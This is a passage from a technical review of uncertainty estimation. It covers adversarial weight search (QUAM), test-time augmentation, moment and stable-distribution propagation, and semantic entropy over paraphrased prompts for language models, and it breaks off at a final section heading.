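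Samples from a larger network can disagree less, although one would expect them to disagree more because the network can fit the same data in more ways. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the width of simple networks and the size of the training set, using ensembles of ten networks and 30 dropout passes. On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks got larger. On CIFAR-10, it was unexpectedly low for large networks with little training data, where it should have been highest. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole.

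The hole also appeared in ensembles of ten larger convolutional networks. Below about 1,000 training images, their epistemic uncertainty rose with training set size and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy doesn't explain the hole in the simple networks, since the larger of these were generally more accurate for a given training set.

Among the simple CIFAR-10 networks, large ones trained on little data and small ones trained on a lot of data both wrongly gave unfamiliar images of house numbers lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar photographs. Large networks with plenty of data, the usual case in practice, detected the house numbers well. Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open. The measure itself may contribute, because it can underestimate disagreement. They did not test corrupted images, so it is unclear how much the hole contributes to overconfidence under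 perturbation.

### Searching for a plausible model that disagrees

One can search for a model that disagrees with the original instead of relying on random samples to include one. Schweighofer and colleagues call their version QUAM (quantification of uncertainty with adversarial models). Epistemic uncertainty averages the difference between models over the posterior, so a rare model with a very different answer can contribute a lot to it. If 1% of the posterior consists of models that differ from the original by 5 units and the rest agree with it, the true average is 0.05. Ten random samples would miss the differing models about 90% of the time and give an estimate of zero.

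For a trained network with weights w and a test input x, QUAM looks for a change δ to the weights that solves

maximise D( p(y|x, w), p(y|x, w + δ) )

subject to log p(w|D) − log p(w + δ|D) ≤ γ

In the first line, D measures how much the two predictions differ. In the constraint, D is the training data, and γ limits how much less probable the new weights may be.

In practice, the method adjusts the weights to make the network predict a chosen class for x. It adds a penalty if the average training loss exceeds the original network's by more than γ, and increases the penalty in stages. It repeats this search for each of the other classes, because searches without a target class tended to find the same alternative each time. It then averages the disagreement over all the models found during these searches, giving more weight to those with a low training loss.

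On a simple problem with two crescents of points, QUAM's uncertainty was closest to HMC's. Dropout, the Laplace approximation and deep ensembles all missed uncertainty far from the decision boundary. On ImageNet, Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well each uncertainty score identified three kinds of difficult case: unknown classes (ImageNet-O), natural photographs of familiar classes that ordinary networks confidently misclassify (ImageNet-A), and ordinary ImageNet photographs that the network misclassified. A result of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

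| Uncertainty score | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the single network | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble of retrained last layers | 0.562 | 0.686 | 0.657 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.796 |
| Ensemble of full networks | 0.709 | 0.874 | 0.780 |
| QUAM, last layer only | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.904 |

The ensemble of retrained last layers did worse than the single network's entropy on every test. QUAM also changed only the last layer, yet it scored best on two tests and practically tied for best on the third, so the fixed features must have kept some useful information about these images. Retraining the last layer probably failed because it kept producing nearly the same weights, not because all the features had collapsed.

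QUAM's main weakness is that a flexible network can often change its answer for one image with little effect on the training loss, even if the image is familiar. QUAM is informative only if answers are harder to change for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and this depends on γ, the penalty and how long the search runs. The ImageNet results suggest that this difference in difficulty can be large enough to be useful.

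QUAM also needs a new search for every input, with access to the training data, and a full run on ImageNet involves up to 1,000 target classes. To reduce the computation, Schweighofer and colleagues changed only the last layer there and limited the search to the most probable classes. QUAM still beat dropout with the same amount of computation. Training one more ensemble member took more computation than running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, but an ensemble is trained only once, whereas QUAM has to search again for every prediction. QUAM is therefore better suited to a few important decisions than to a live video stream. These experiments tested how well QUAM ranks inputs by uncertainty, but not whether it gives calibrated probabilities or how it behaves as noise or blur increases.

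## Sampling perturbed inputs, and computing the spread without sampling

QUAM and most of the other methods so far change the network's weights. One can also leave the weights alone and change the input, which works on any trained network and needs no retraining. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random perturbation that should not change the correct answer, such as a small rotation or weak Gaussian noise.
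2. Apply it N times to the input x, with a fresh random draw each time, to get the copies x̃₁ to x̃_N.
3. Run the same network on every copy.
4. Combine the outputs, and use their variation as the measure of uncertainty.

Test-time augmentation averages the predicted probabilities over all the perturbed copies of the input. Consistency-based methods use the fraction of copies assigned to a class as the confidence in that class. Monte Carlo input propagation draws the copies from a known noise distribution, for instance from a sensor's data sheet, and calculates the mean and variance of the outputs. For a language model, paraphrases of the prompt can serve as the copies.

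Changing a network's input can have the same effect as changing its weights. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, moving the input by Δx changes that layer's output by WΔx, and some change to W would do the same for that input. Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, argue that when the perturbations are small, either change can reproduce the effect of the other, so suitable input noise can approximate sampling from the posterior. Their argument also assumes almost unlimited training data. Their error bound becomes small when the number of examples far exceeds the square of the number of weights, so a network with 100,000 weights would need far more than 10 billion examples. Wang and Ji do not think these conditions must hold strictly in practice, but their theory does not support using large perturbations.

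### What the radius does

The result depends largely on the strength, or radius, of the sampler's perturbation. Suppose a straight boundary separates two classes and an input lies at distance m from it. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε in every direction, the share of copies that keep the original label is Φ(m/ε), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

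| Radius ε | Share that keep the label, m = 0.5 | Share that keep the label, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

At the smallest radius all the copies agree, and at the largest the copies of each input split about evenly. The share is informative only at radii in between, and even there it depends as much on ε as on the input. Drawing more copies would only give a more precise estimate of the same share.

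With real images, a large radius also destroys the content. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, measured this with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. They made 100 copies of each test image and replaced the network's confidence in class k by the share of votes for it:

c_k(x) = (1/T) Σ 1[ŷ(x̃_t) = k], for t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of copies, ŷ is the predicted class, and the bracket is 1 if the prediction is k and 0 otherwise. Random crops and horizontal flips, which the network had also seen in training, reduced the ECE a lot. Adding weak random colour changes reduced it further, below the level reached by temperature scaling, with little effect on accuracy. Once the strength of the colour changes passed 0.1, accuracy began to fall and the ECE rose sharply. Adding blur made both worse. Tao and colleagues think the network could no longer recognise the altered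 images. If so, disagreement between the copies beyond that point mostly reflects the damage done by the sampler rather than the network's uncertainty about the original image.

An image that is already damaged is harder to handle. If it contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the sampler adds noise of 0.1, the noise in the copies has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32. The copies are barely noisier than the image itself, so the network will probably give them all the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Raising the sampler's noise to 0.3 would bring the total to 0.42 and produce more disagreement, but much of it would come from the added noise. In both cases, the copies are scattered around the damaged image rather than the clean one. Distance-aware models don't need a sampler because they compare an input with the training data in a single pass.

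### When test-time augmentation hurts

Many practitioners treat test-time augmentation as an improvement with no drawbacks. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, points out that it tacitly assumes the average prediction on altered copies of an input is close to the prediction on the original. Medeiros tested this assumption on three sets of small medical images (tissue samples, skin lesions and blood cells) with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to an 18-layer network. The copies combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur and changes in brightness and contrast.

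Averaging 50 copies lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases. The 18-layer network's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.4% on tissue images. In the detailed results for the convolutional networks, the largest drop came when a single altered copy replaced the original, and adding more copies recovered only part of it. A smaller convolutional network, for example, lost 37.0 percentage points with one copy and 28.6 with 50. This differs from the abstract, which describes accuracy as getting worse with more copies. If the loss came only from random variation between copies, averaging should have removed almost all of it, so the remaining loss is bias.

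The effect on calibration depended on how well calibrated the network already was. On blood cells, the smaller convolutional network's ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.136. On skin lesions, the 18-layer network's ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.039, and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points, the only accuracy gain among the 12 cases. That network was probably overconfident, so spreading out its probabilities would have improved its calibration.

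Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages recorded during training. Those averages came from unaltered images and did not fit the altered copies. In a test with ten copies that also included the original image, recalculating the averages on altered images cut the 18-layer network's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3. But the same fix made results worse on tissue images, and logistic regression, which has no batch normalisation, still lost 7.7 points on blood cells. A simpler explanation that covers all these cases is that the models had not learned to ignore the sampler's changes. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so a small rotation changed a large fraction of the pixels, and the losses may be smaller at higher resolution.

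With one altered copy, including the original image reduced the smaller network's loss on tissue images from 37.0 to 8.6 points. With ten or more altered copies, the original counted for little in the average, and most of the benefit disappeared.

### What consistency adds to a single confidence score

Running a large network hundreds of times per image is slow, so Tao and colleagues moved the noise to the logits. Their final method runs the network once, adds random noise to the logits 1,000 separate times, and counts how often each class has the highest logit. They choose the type and strength of the noise by minimising ECE on validation images. For a 50-layer network, this lowered ECE from 0.043 to 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.175 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reached 0.014 and 0.057, respectively.

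The method works because the softmax function gives nearly the same confidence to different large logit gaps. With two classes, gaps of 5 and 12 both give a confidence above 99%. If each logit receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, the top class still has the highest logit in 88% of draws for the smaller gap and 99.8% for the larger. Tao and colleagues found that very confident mistakes tend to have smaller gaps than very confident correct answers, so voting across the noisy draws lowers confidence more on the mistakes.

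However, when noise is added to the logits, the resulting confidence is still a function of the original logits. The method is therefore closer to temperature scaling than to a test of whether the answer stays the same when the input changes. The experiments also used undamaged images, and a noise strength tuned on them may not suit damaged ones. The NLL got worse as well, possibly because a class that receives no votes gets a probability of zero.

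In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026), Kalita and Singh examined whether votes on altered images provide information that a single run doesn't. They altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, weak noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers, the share of alterations that leave the predicted label unchanged and 1 minus the mean change in confidence.

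They also proved when a label can change. Let the margin γ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the vector of changes that an alteration causes in the logits. For another class to overtake the winner, the gap between them must shrink by at least γ, which requires

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

For example, a prediction with a margin of 4 can change only if the logits move by at least 2.83. One run already gives the margin, so votes can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to move by different amounts.

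On clean images with similar margins, the size of the movement ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 51.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. With 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the full consistency score ranked right answers above wrong ones 90.4% of the time. Ordinary confidence did so 92.0% of the time and needed one run instead of seven. Test-time augmentation with flips and two-pixel shifts reached 93.9%, so averaging predictions over mildly altered copies can help even where counting disagreements doesn't. When Kalita and Singh tried all six alterations at five strengths, the consistency score's result fell from 90.3% at the mildest to 75.5% at the strongest, another sign that a large radius makes the score less reliable.

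The consistency score did beat the margin on noisy images, by 5 to 11 percentage points under the four noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, where mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Blurring was the most useful single alteration and reached 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. The radius example doesn't cover this case, because here the sampler undoes part of the corruption.

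The benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine consistency with confidence. On noise, it gained 13 percentage points when trained on labelled examples of noise, but only 0.2 points when trained on blur, weather and digital corruptions. On blur, adding consistency made the ranking 4.6 points worse when the model was trained on the other corruption families. A user would therefore need to know roughly what kind of corruption to expect.

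These tests measure ranking, and the votes can also be badly calibrated. On retinal scans, an 18-layer network kept its label under 91% of the alterations but was right only 63% of the time. The share is still about 90% without the one alteration, of six, that left these scans unchanged. Part of the gap arose because class frequencies differed between the training and test data. A network that has learned the wrong features would also be expected to keep making the same mistakes when the input is altered, since a small rotation does nothing to correct them.

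### Sampling a known noise distribution

The radius is no longer arbitrary if the user knows how noisy the sensor is. Ji, Ren and Law (2019), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They ran 50,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 digits through a convolutional network and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the score for the original prediction. The spread was very small when the network was almost certain and larger when it was less certain.

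Most of the 784 pixel directions hardly affected the score, so Ji and colleagues approximated it using only the one or two directions that mattered most. To find these, they calculated how the score changed with each pixel in 667 noisy copies and combined the results. They then fitted a quadratic curve to the score along those directions and evaluated the curve instead of the network. The means and standard deviations agreed well with those from full sampling and took about a hundredth of the computation. For most digits, one direction and a nearly straight line were enough at moderate noise. At a noise standard deviation of 50, one example needed two directions, and a single curve fitted it less well.

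This kind of sampling simulates adding known noise to a clean digit. An operator usually has only a noisy reading and doesn't know the clean value. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the sensor adds noise with variance 1, and the reading is 2. Sampling around the reading gives values with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The true value, given that reading, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The two distributions are nearly the same when the noise is small compared with the natural variation, but they diverge under strong perturbation.

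### One ReLU without sampling

Moment propagation calculates the mean and variance of the output layer by layer. A linear layer with weights A and bias b turns a Gaussian input with mean μ and covariance Σ into an exactly Gaussian output with mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ. Activation functions such as the ReLU are harder to handle because they turn a Gaussian input into a non-Gaussian output.

For a single ReLU, the mean and variance still have exact formulas, which Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, use as a starting point. If the input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and X is the output, then

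E[X] = σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ)

E[X²] = μσφ(μ/σ) + (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. For μ = 1 and σ = 3, φ(1/3) is 0.377 and Φ(1/3) is 0.631. The mean is 3 × 0.377 + 0.631 = 1.76, and the second moment is 3 × 0.377 + 10 × 0.631 = 7.44. The variance is 7.44 − 1.76² ≈ 4.33, so the standard deviation is 2.08.

Linearisation is an approximation that takes less compute. It replaces the ReLU with its tangent line at the mean input, which has slope 1 if the mean is positive and 0 if it is negative.

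| Input mean and standard deviation | Linearised output | Exact output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.00 and 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 and 3.00 | 1.76 and 2.08 |
| −1 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0.76 and 1.41 |

Linearisation is almost exact for weak noise, but for strong noise it overstates the spread in the second row and misses it completely in the third. Sampling avoids both errors, but 100 samples would leave a standard error of 0.21 in the estimated mean of 1.76, and reducing that to 0.02 would take about 10,000 samples.

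Thompson and McCrory extended the formulas to pairs of correlated units, which gives the exact output mean and variance for a network with one hidden layer. They checked the formulas against Monte Carlo sampling on a small network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to a million reduced the difference between the sampled and exact means by a factor of 32, as expected from the square-root rule.

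### Errors that build up in deeper networks

The second hidden layer's inputs are no longer Gaussian, but most methods treat them as if they were. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derived exact means and covariances for each layer under that assumption and compared the results with lengthy sampling on random networks. When the input variance was large, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance was typically about 340 times larger for linearisation than for their method.

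Their method can also fail badly. In one of their examples, a hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the output switches on only if the value exceeds 3, so the true output is always off. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. The calculated output is therefore uncertain even though the true output never changes. The formulas also don't cover softmax, so they can't handle attention layers, and the final class probabilities need another approximation.

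Ignoring correlations between units usually saves computation but can make the computed spread far too small. If a layer contains m identical copies of an input with variance 1 and the next layer averages them, the output still has variance 1. A calculation that treats the copies as independent gives a variance of 1/m, or 0.01 for 100 copies.

Tracking more than the mean and covariance can reduce the error from the Gaussian assumption. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, also tracked higher-order cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. For random networks with hundreds of inputs and four hidden layers of 256 units, they estimated the mean output more accurately than sampling did at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with over 100 times less error.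 But the weights were random, the inputs were exactly Gaussian, and the estimates were of the average output over many inputs, not the confidence on one damaged photograph.

### Stable distribution propagation

Stable distributions, such as the Gaussian and the Cauchy, keep their form under rescaling and the addition of independent variables. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, pass them through a network by linearising it. For a Gaussian input with mean x and covariance Σ, the output's mean is the ordinary prediction f(x) and its covariance is JΣJᵀ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The method therefore works on a trained network without changing its predictions.

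Petersen and colleagues proved that linearisation gives the best Gaussian approximation to a single ReLU by total variation, which is 1 minus the overlap between two distributions. This is consistent with the table above, which uses a different criterion. For an input with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, the total variation is 0.37 for linearisation and 0.40 for a Gaussian with the exact mean and variance. Linearisation overlaps more with the true distribution even though it gives a standard deviation of 3 and the true value is 2.08. With an input mean of −1, the best approximation by total variation is a point at zero, with no spread. For error bars, an accurate variance matters more than overlap.

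They tested the method under Gaussian input noise on a network with four ReLU layers that classifies irises from flower measurements. The table shows how much each method's predicted output distribution overlaps with the distribution from a million samples, where 1 is perfect. The method in the last column uses exact formulas for each unit but ignores correlations.

| Input noise | Stable propagation | Gaussian fitted to 100 samples | Moment matching, no correlations |
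|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.808 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.738 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.674 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.644 | 0.170 |

Stable propagation does better than the 100 samples at every level, but its overlap still drops by almost a third. Keeping the correlations matters much more here than using the exact formula for each unit.

For an 18-layer network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the total variation between the predicted and sampled class distributions rose from 0.0007 to 0.037 as the noise level rose from 0.01 to 0.1. The error was still small, but it grew about fiftyfold for a tenfold increase in noise. Propagating the full covariance took about 25 times as long as an ordinary pass, so for a network of this kind the method is not much faster than drawing a few dozen samples.

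### Ensemble density propagation

Sampling and moment propagation can also be combined. Carannante, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the weights Gaussian distributions and calculated the mean and covariance after each linear step. At each activation function, they drew random values from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, passed them through the function and estimated a new mean and covariance from the results. No sample therefore passes through the whole network. They linearised the softmax at the end.

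The table gives accuracy on MNIST with Gaussian noise added to the test digits. The linearised version is an earlier method that also propagates means and covariances but linearises the activation functions.

| Noise variance | Ensemble density propagation | Linearised version | Variational inference with sampled weights | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 94% | 86% | 79% |
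| 0.2 | 86% | 85% | 76% | 70% |

The gain over an ordinary network is large, but the linearised version comes within one percentage point of the sampling version throughout. So most of the robustness seems to come from training with propagated uncertainty rather than from sampling at the activation functions.

The table does not measure calibration. Carannante and colleagues describe the output variances as calibrated, but one of their examples contradicts this. For a noisy digit 2, the network gave the correct class a mean probability of 0.983 with a variance of 0.046. A quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a variance above 0.983 × 0.017, or about 0.017. The reported variance is therefore not a valid spread of probabilities, probably because the method linearises the softmax, though such variances may still rank images by uncertainty.

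### Sampling and propagation on two crescents

In *Unified Uncertainties*, Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024) compared input sampling with linearised propagation on two interlocking crescents of points. They trained small networks with a noise level of 0.1, then raised the stated input noise to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They paired each approach with several ways of sampling weights, including dropout and ensembles of five, and split the resulting uncertainty into input, epistemic and aleatoric parts.

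Under heavy input noise, sampling blurred the decision boundary until it lost its shape, while propagation kept it clear. However, only sampling's uncertainty estimates reflected the added input uncertainty.

The formulas explain much of this. Linearisation uses the network's output at the original input as its mean, so the stated noise cannot move the boundary. But a blurred boundary may be more accurate at a noise level of 1, because the crescents in the standard version of this dataset have a radius of 1, and noise that large leaves a point's true position very unclear.

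The input uncertainty may be missing partly because of how the uncertainty is labelled. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues calculate the input part from the variation among mean predictions, which doesn't depend on the stated noise under linearisation. The noise instead affects the variances, whose average is counted as epistemic uncertainty, and that did rise. The total may therefore have responded to the noise even though the input part didn't. Propagation also took much less computation than sampling. With 20 weight samples and 100 input samples, for example, full sampling would need 2,000 runs of the network, while propagation would need about 20, each of which also requires calculating derivatives.

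### Correct propagation and calibration

Even a perfect calculation of the spread describes only how a given network responds to a stated noise distribution. Calibration also requires the noise model and the network to be right. Suppose a network returns a sensor's true value when there is no noise, and the user states a noise standard deviation of 3. Exact propagation then gives a 95% interval of the reading plus or minus 5.9. If the real standard deviation is 6, this interval contains the true value only 67% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 3 but the sensor has drifted by 6, coverage falls to 48%.

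Most of the tests above used independent Gaussian noise, while brightness and fog change many pixels together. If 100 pixels each have a weight of 0.1, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically changes the logit by about 0.5, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Raising every pixel by 0.5 changes the logit by 5. An interval based on the independent noise would be too narrow to include a change that large.

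## Sampling answers from language models when the prompt is perturbed

A language model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same prompt because it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Answers that vary a lot suggest the model is unsure. But they show only how it responds to one exact wording, and it may answer differently if the question is reworded.

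Counting distinct strings would overstate the variation, because "USA" and "the United States" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, therefore groups answers by meaning. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, use a simple version:

1. Draw k answers to the same prompt and extract the short final answer from each.
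2. Use a second model to judge whether one answer implies another, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the share p_c of answers in each group, and then the entropy H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

If ten answers form groups of nine and one, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of ten answers can range from 0, when they all match, to ln 10 = 2.30, when they all differ. The share of the largest group, here 0.9, can serve as the model's confidence.

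The score depends on how well the grouping works. An early version by Pishehvar and colleagues compared full answers instead of short ones. When they asked for the capital of Australia, several answers correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. These answers did not imply one another, so the entropy was near its maximum even though the model almost always named the same city.

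On intact prompts, semantic entropy can help tell wrong answers from right ones. Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model, on 250 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A random wrong answer had higher entropy than a random right one 87.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking the problems by the number of steps in the reference solution scored 64.9% on the same measure. On artificial arithmetic problems, however, entropy had little or no advantage over a simple count of the digits and operations in the question. Entropy scored 83.0% and 86.7% in two runs, while the count scored 83.9% and 83.0%.

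### A wrong answer with zero entropy

Suppose a language model is asked ten times who became British prime minister after Arthur Balfour. Nine answers name Henry Campbell-Bannerman, which is right, and one names H. H. Asquith. The entropy is 0.33 and the confidence is 0.9. Someone then rewords the question, and all ten answers name Asquith. The entropy falls to 0 and the confidence rises to 1, although every answer is wrong.

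Drawing more samples might help if the answers agreed by chance. If the reworded prompt gave Asquith a probability of 0.9, ten answers would all name him 35% of the time, and a larger sample would probably include the alternative. If the probability is very close to 1, no practical number of samples will include it.

The entropy decomposition for sampled weights also applies to prompt wordings. If the two wordings are equally likely, the averaged distribution gives Campbell-Bannerman 0.45 and Asquith 0.55, with an entropy of 0.69. The mean entropy at a fixed wording is only 0.16. The other 0.53 comes from the difference between the wordings, which sampling from only one of them does not measure.

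### Averaging over paraphrases

The obvious remedy is to sample the wording too. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, define the model's answer distribution for a question as the average over its m possible wordings t_i:

Q = (1/m) Σ Q(t_i)

Some methods estimate uncertainty by asking a model a few paraphrases of a question and pooling the answers. This treats all wordings as equally likely, although people phrase some questions one way far more often than others.

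They tested the idea with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. They used semantic entropy and their own measure, embedding variance, which turns each answer into a vector and adds up the variances of the components, so that answers with similar meanings count as partial agreement. The table shows how often, in percent, each measure ranked a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one.

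| Answers per question | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, embedding variance | Natural Questions, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, embedding variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from one wording | 75.6 | 79.0 | 60.2 | 66.8 |
| 1 from each of 6 wordings | 80.3 | 84.9 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| 12 from one wording | 80.1 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| 2 from each of 6 wordings | 82.0 | 86.4 | 63.3 | 72.0 |

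Six answers, one to each of six wordings, were at least as informative as twelve answers to a single wording. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, improved the ranking but reduced accuracy. The gains on Natural Questions were small, and semantic entropy was still a weak indicator there.

Cox and colleagues call this result better calibration, but it concerns only ranking. They also used paraphrases that keep the question clear, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the prompt is badly damaged.

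Paraphrasing questions helped the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Meta's open model, more than the base version, which lacked the chat version's further training on human feedback. With uncertainty measured by embedding variance across twelve answers per question, using six wordings of each question raised the chat version's score for ranking errors on TriviaQA from 79.2% to 83.6%. The base version's score rose from 87.5% to 88.1%. The chat version's score with paraphrases was still lower than the base version's score without them.

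Cox and colleagues conclude that this further training makes a model more sensitive to wording. They also report that differences between wordings made up 38.0% of the chat model's variance on TriviaQA and 34.0% of the base model's, with two wordings and six answers to each. This comparison is less convincing, because their formula assigns a share of 50% to any question whose answers all agree. If they averaged the shares over questions, a chat model would score higher simply because its answers agreed more often. With six wordings and two answers to each, where 50% is also the benchmark for a model unaffected by wording, the difference shrinks to 0.7 points.

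### Comparing the questions with the answers

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical reason for perturbing the prompt. Let f* be the true function and f̂ the model, both with a single number as output. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, but only in directions that leave f* unchanged to first order. For small σ, the variance of the model's output is then

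Var(f̂) / σ² ≈ ‖∇f̂‖² sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients of f̂ and f*. If the model responds to the same features as the true function, θ is 0 and its output barely varies. A large variance therefore reveals a model that responds to things that should not matter.

A model can have a small variance and still be wrong. If its output is always 5 too high, it has the same gradient as the true function, so its variance is also close to zero. Similarly, a language model can give the same wrong answer to ten paraphrases of a question. The formula also requires small perturbations, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for a heavily garbled prompt.

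Inv-Entropy applies the idea to text. It asks the original question and several reworded versions, then measures how similar the questions are to one another and how similar the answers are. Dividing each row of the question similarities by its sum gives a matrix P_x of probabilities, and the answers give P_y in the same way. The product of the two matrices defines the probability of question x_i given answer y_j:

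P(x_i | y_j) = (P_y P_x)[j, i]

The uncertainty score is −Σ P(x_i | y_i) log P(x_i | y_i), averaged over repeated draws of the answers. Suppose ten wordings of the prompt each have a similarity of 0.8 to the others and 1 to themselves. If all ten answers are identical, the score is 2.30. If the answers have nothing in common, it rises to 2.57. Unanimous wrong answers also score 2.30, so this method can't detect them either.

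Song and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using nine paraphrases per question, on three sets of factual questions, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and on GSM8K. They also ran Llama-3.1-8B. The GPT-3.5 results below use the same ranking percentage as before, and the middle column gives the best of the other existing methods they tried.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best other existing method | Inv-Entropy |
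|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 57.9 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| SciQ | 67.9 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| Natural Questions | 66.1 | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| MMLU | 51.8 | 64.8 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 58.9 | 67.8 | 69.5 |

Inv-Entropy comes first on every dataset, but its lead over the best rival is clearly larger than the stated error margins of about 4 to 6 points only on MMLU. Its 20.9-point gain over semantic entropy on TriviaQA may partly reflect a weak baseline, since Cox and colleagues got 75.6% from semantic entropy with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same dataset, using only six answers to one wording. The choice of questions, the grouping of answers or other details of the set-up could explain the difference between the two semantic entropy results, and the problem with the Canberra answers shows how much grouping can matter.

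The Brier score also improved over semantic entropy on all five datasets, for example from 0.166 to 0.128 on TriviaQA. But Song and colleagues first used a fitted curve to convert each method's scores into probabilities. The improvement therefore shows that the scores contain more information about errors, but it doesn't show that the unconverted scores are calibrated.

They also tried stronger rewording, which swaps key words for synonyms or for broader or narrower terms, deletes some, and recombines pieces of the resulting sentences. This ranked errors better than ordinary paraphrases did on the three datasets they compared. But some of these edits can change the question's meaning, so the perturbation radius matters for text as it does for images.

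### Rewording and the order of the evidence

A later experiment suggests that ordinary paraphrase may matter less than these results imply. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gave two small GPT-4-series models evidence about which of three states was true. The scenarios were simulated, so the correct probability of each state was known exactly. Dixon read the models' probabilities for the possible answers directly instead of sampling answers. Dixon then used a correction, fitted on separate scenarios, to convert those probabilities into probabilities of the states.

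The perturbation test used 24 scenarios, each run twice. Dixon counted how often the estimated probabilities stayed within a preset distance of those from the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Paraphrasing pushed the estimate outside the margin in at most 3 of 48 runs, while moving the evidence did so in 14 and 9. A test that only paraphrases the question would therefore miss much of the sensitivity to layout. The sample is small, and although the estimates moved, the result does not show that they became overconfident.

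The finding is compatible with the benefit of paraphrase averaging. Dixon supplied all the evidence in the prompt and offered three possible states, while the trivia questions required the model to recall a fact and put it in its own words. Recall may depend more on phrasing. Dixon's models were also newer, and the fitted correction could have absorbed some of the variation.

In the same work, the entropy of the models' answer probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the true probabilities before the correction (about −0.001), but the correlation rose to 0.742 afterwards. So the spread over possible answers was not by itself a measure of how uncertain a reader should be given the evidence. Variation between repeated runs accounted for less than 2% of the squared error on new scenarios, so more runs would have removed very little of it.

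### Typos, split words and graded noise

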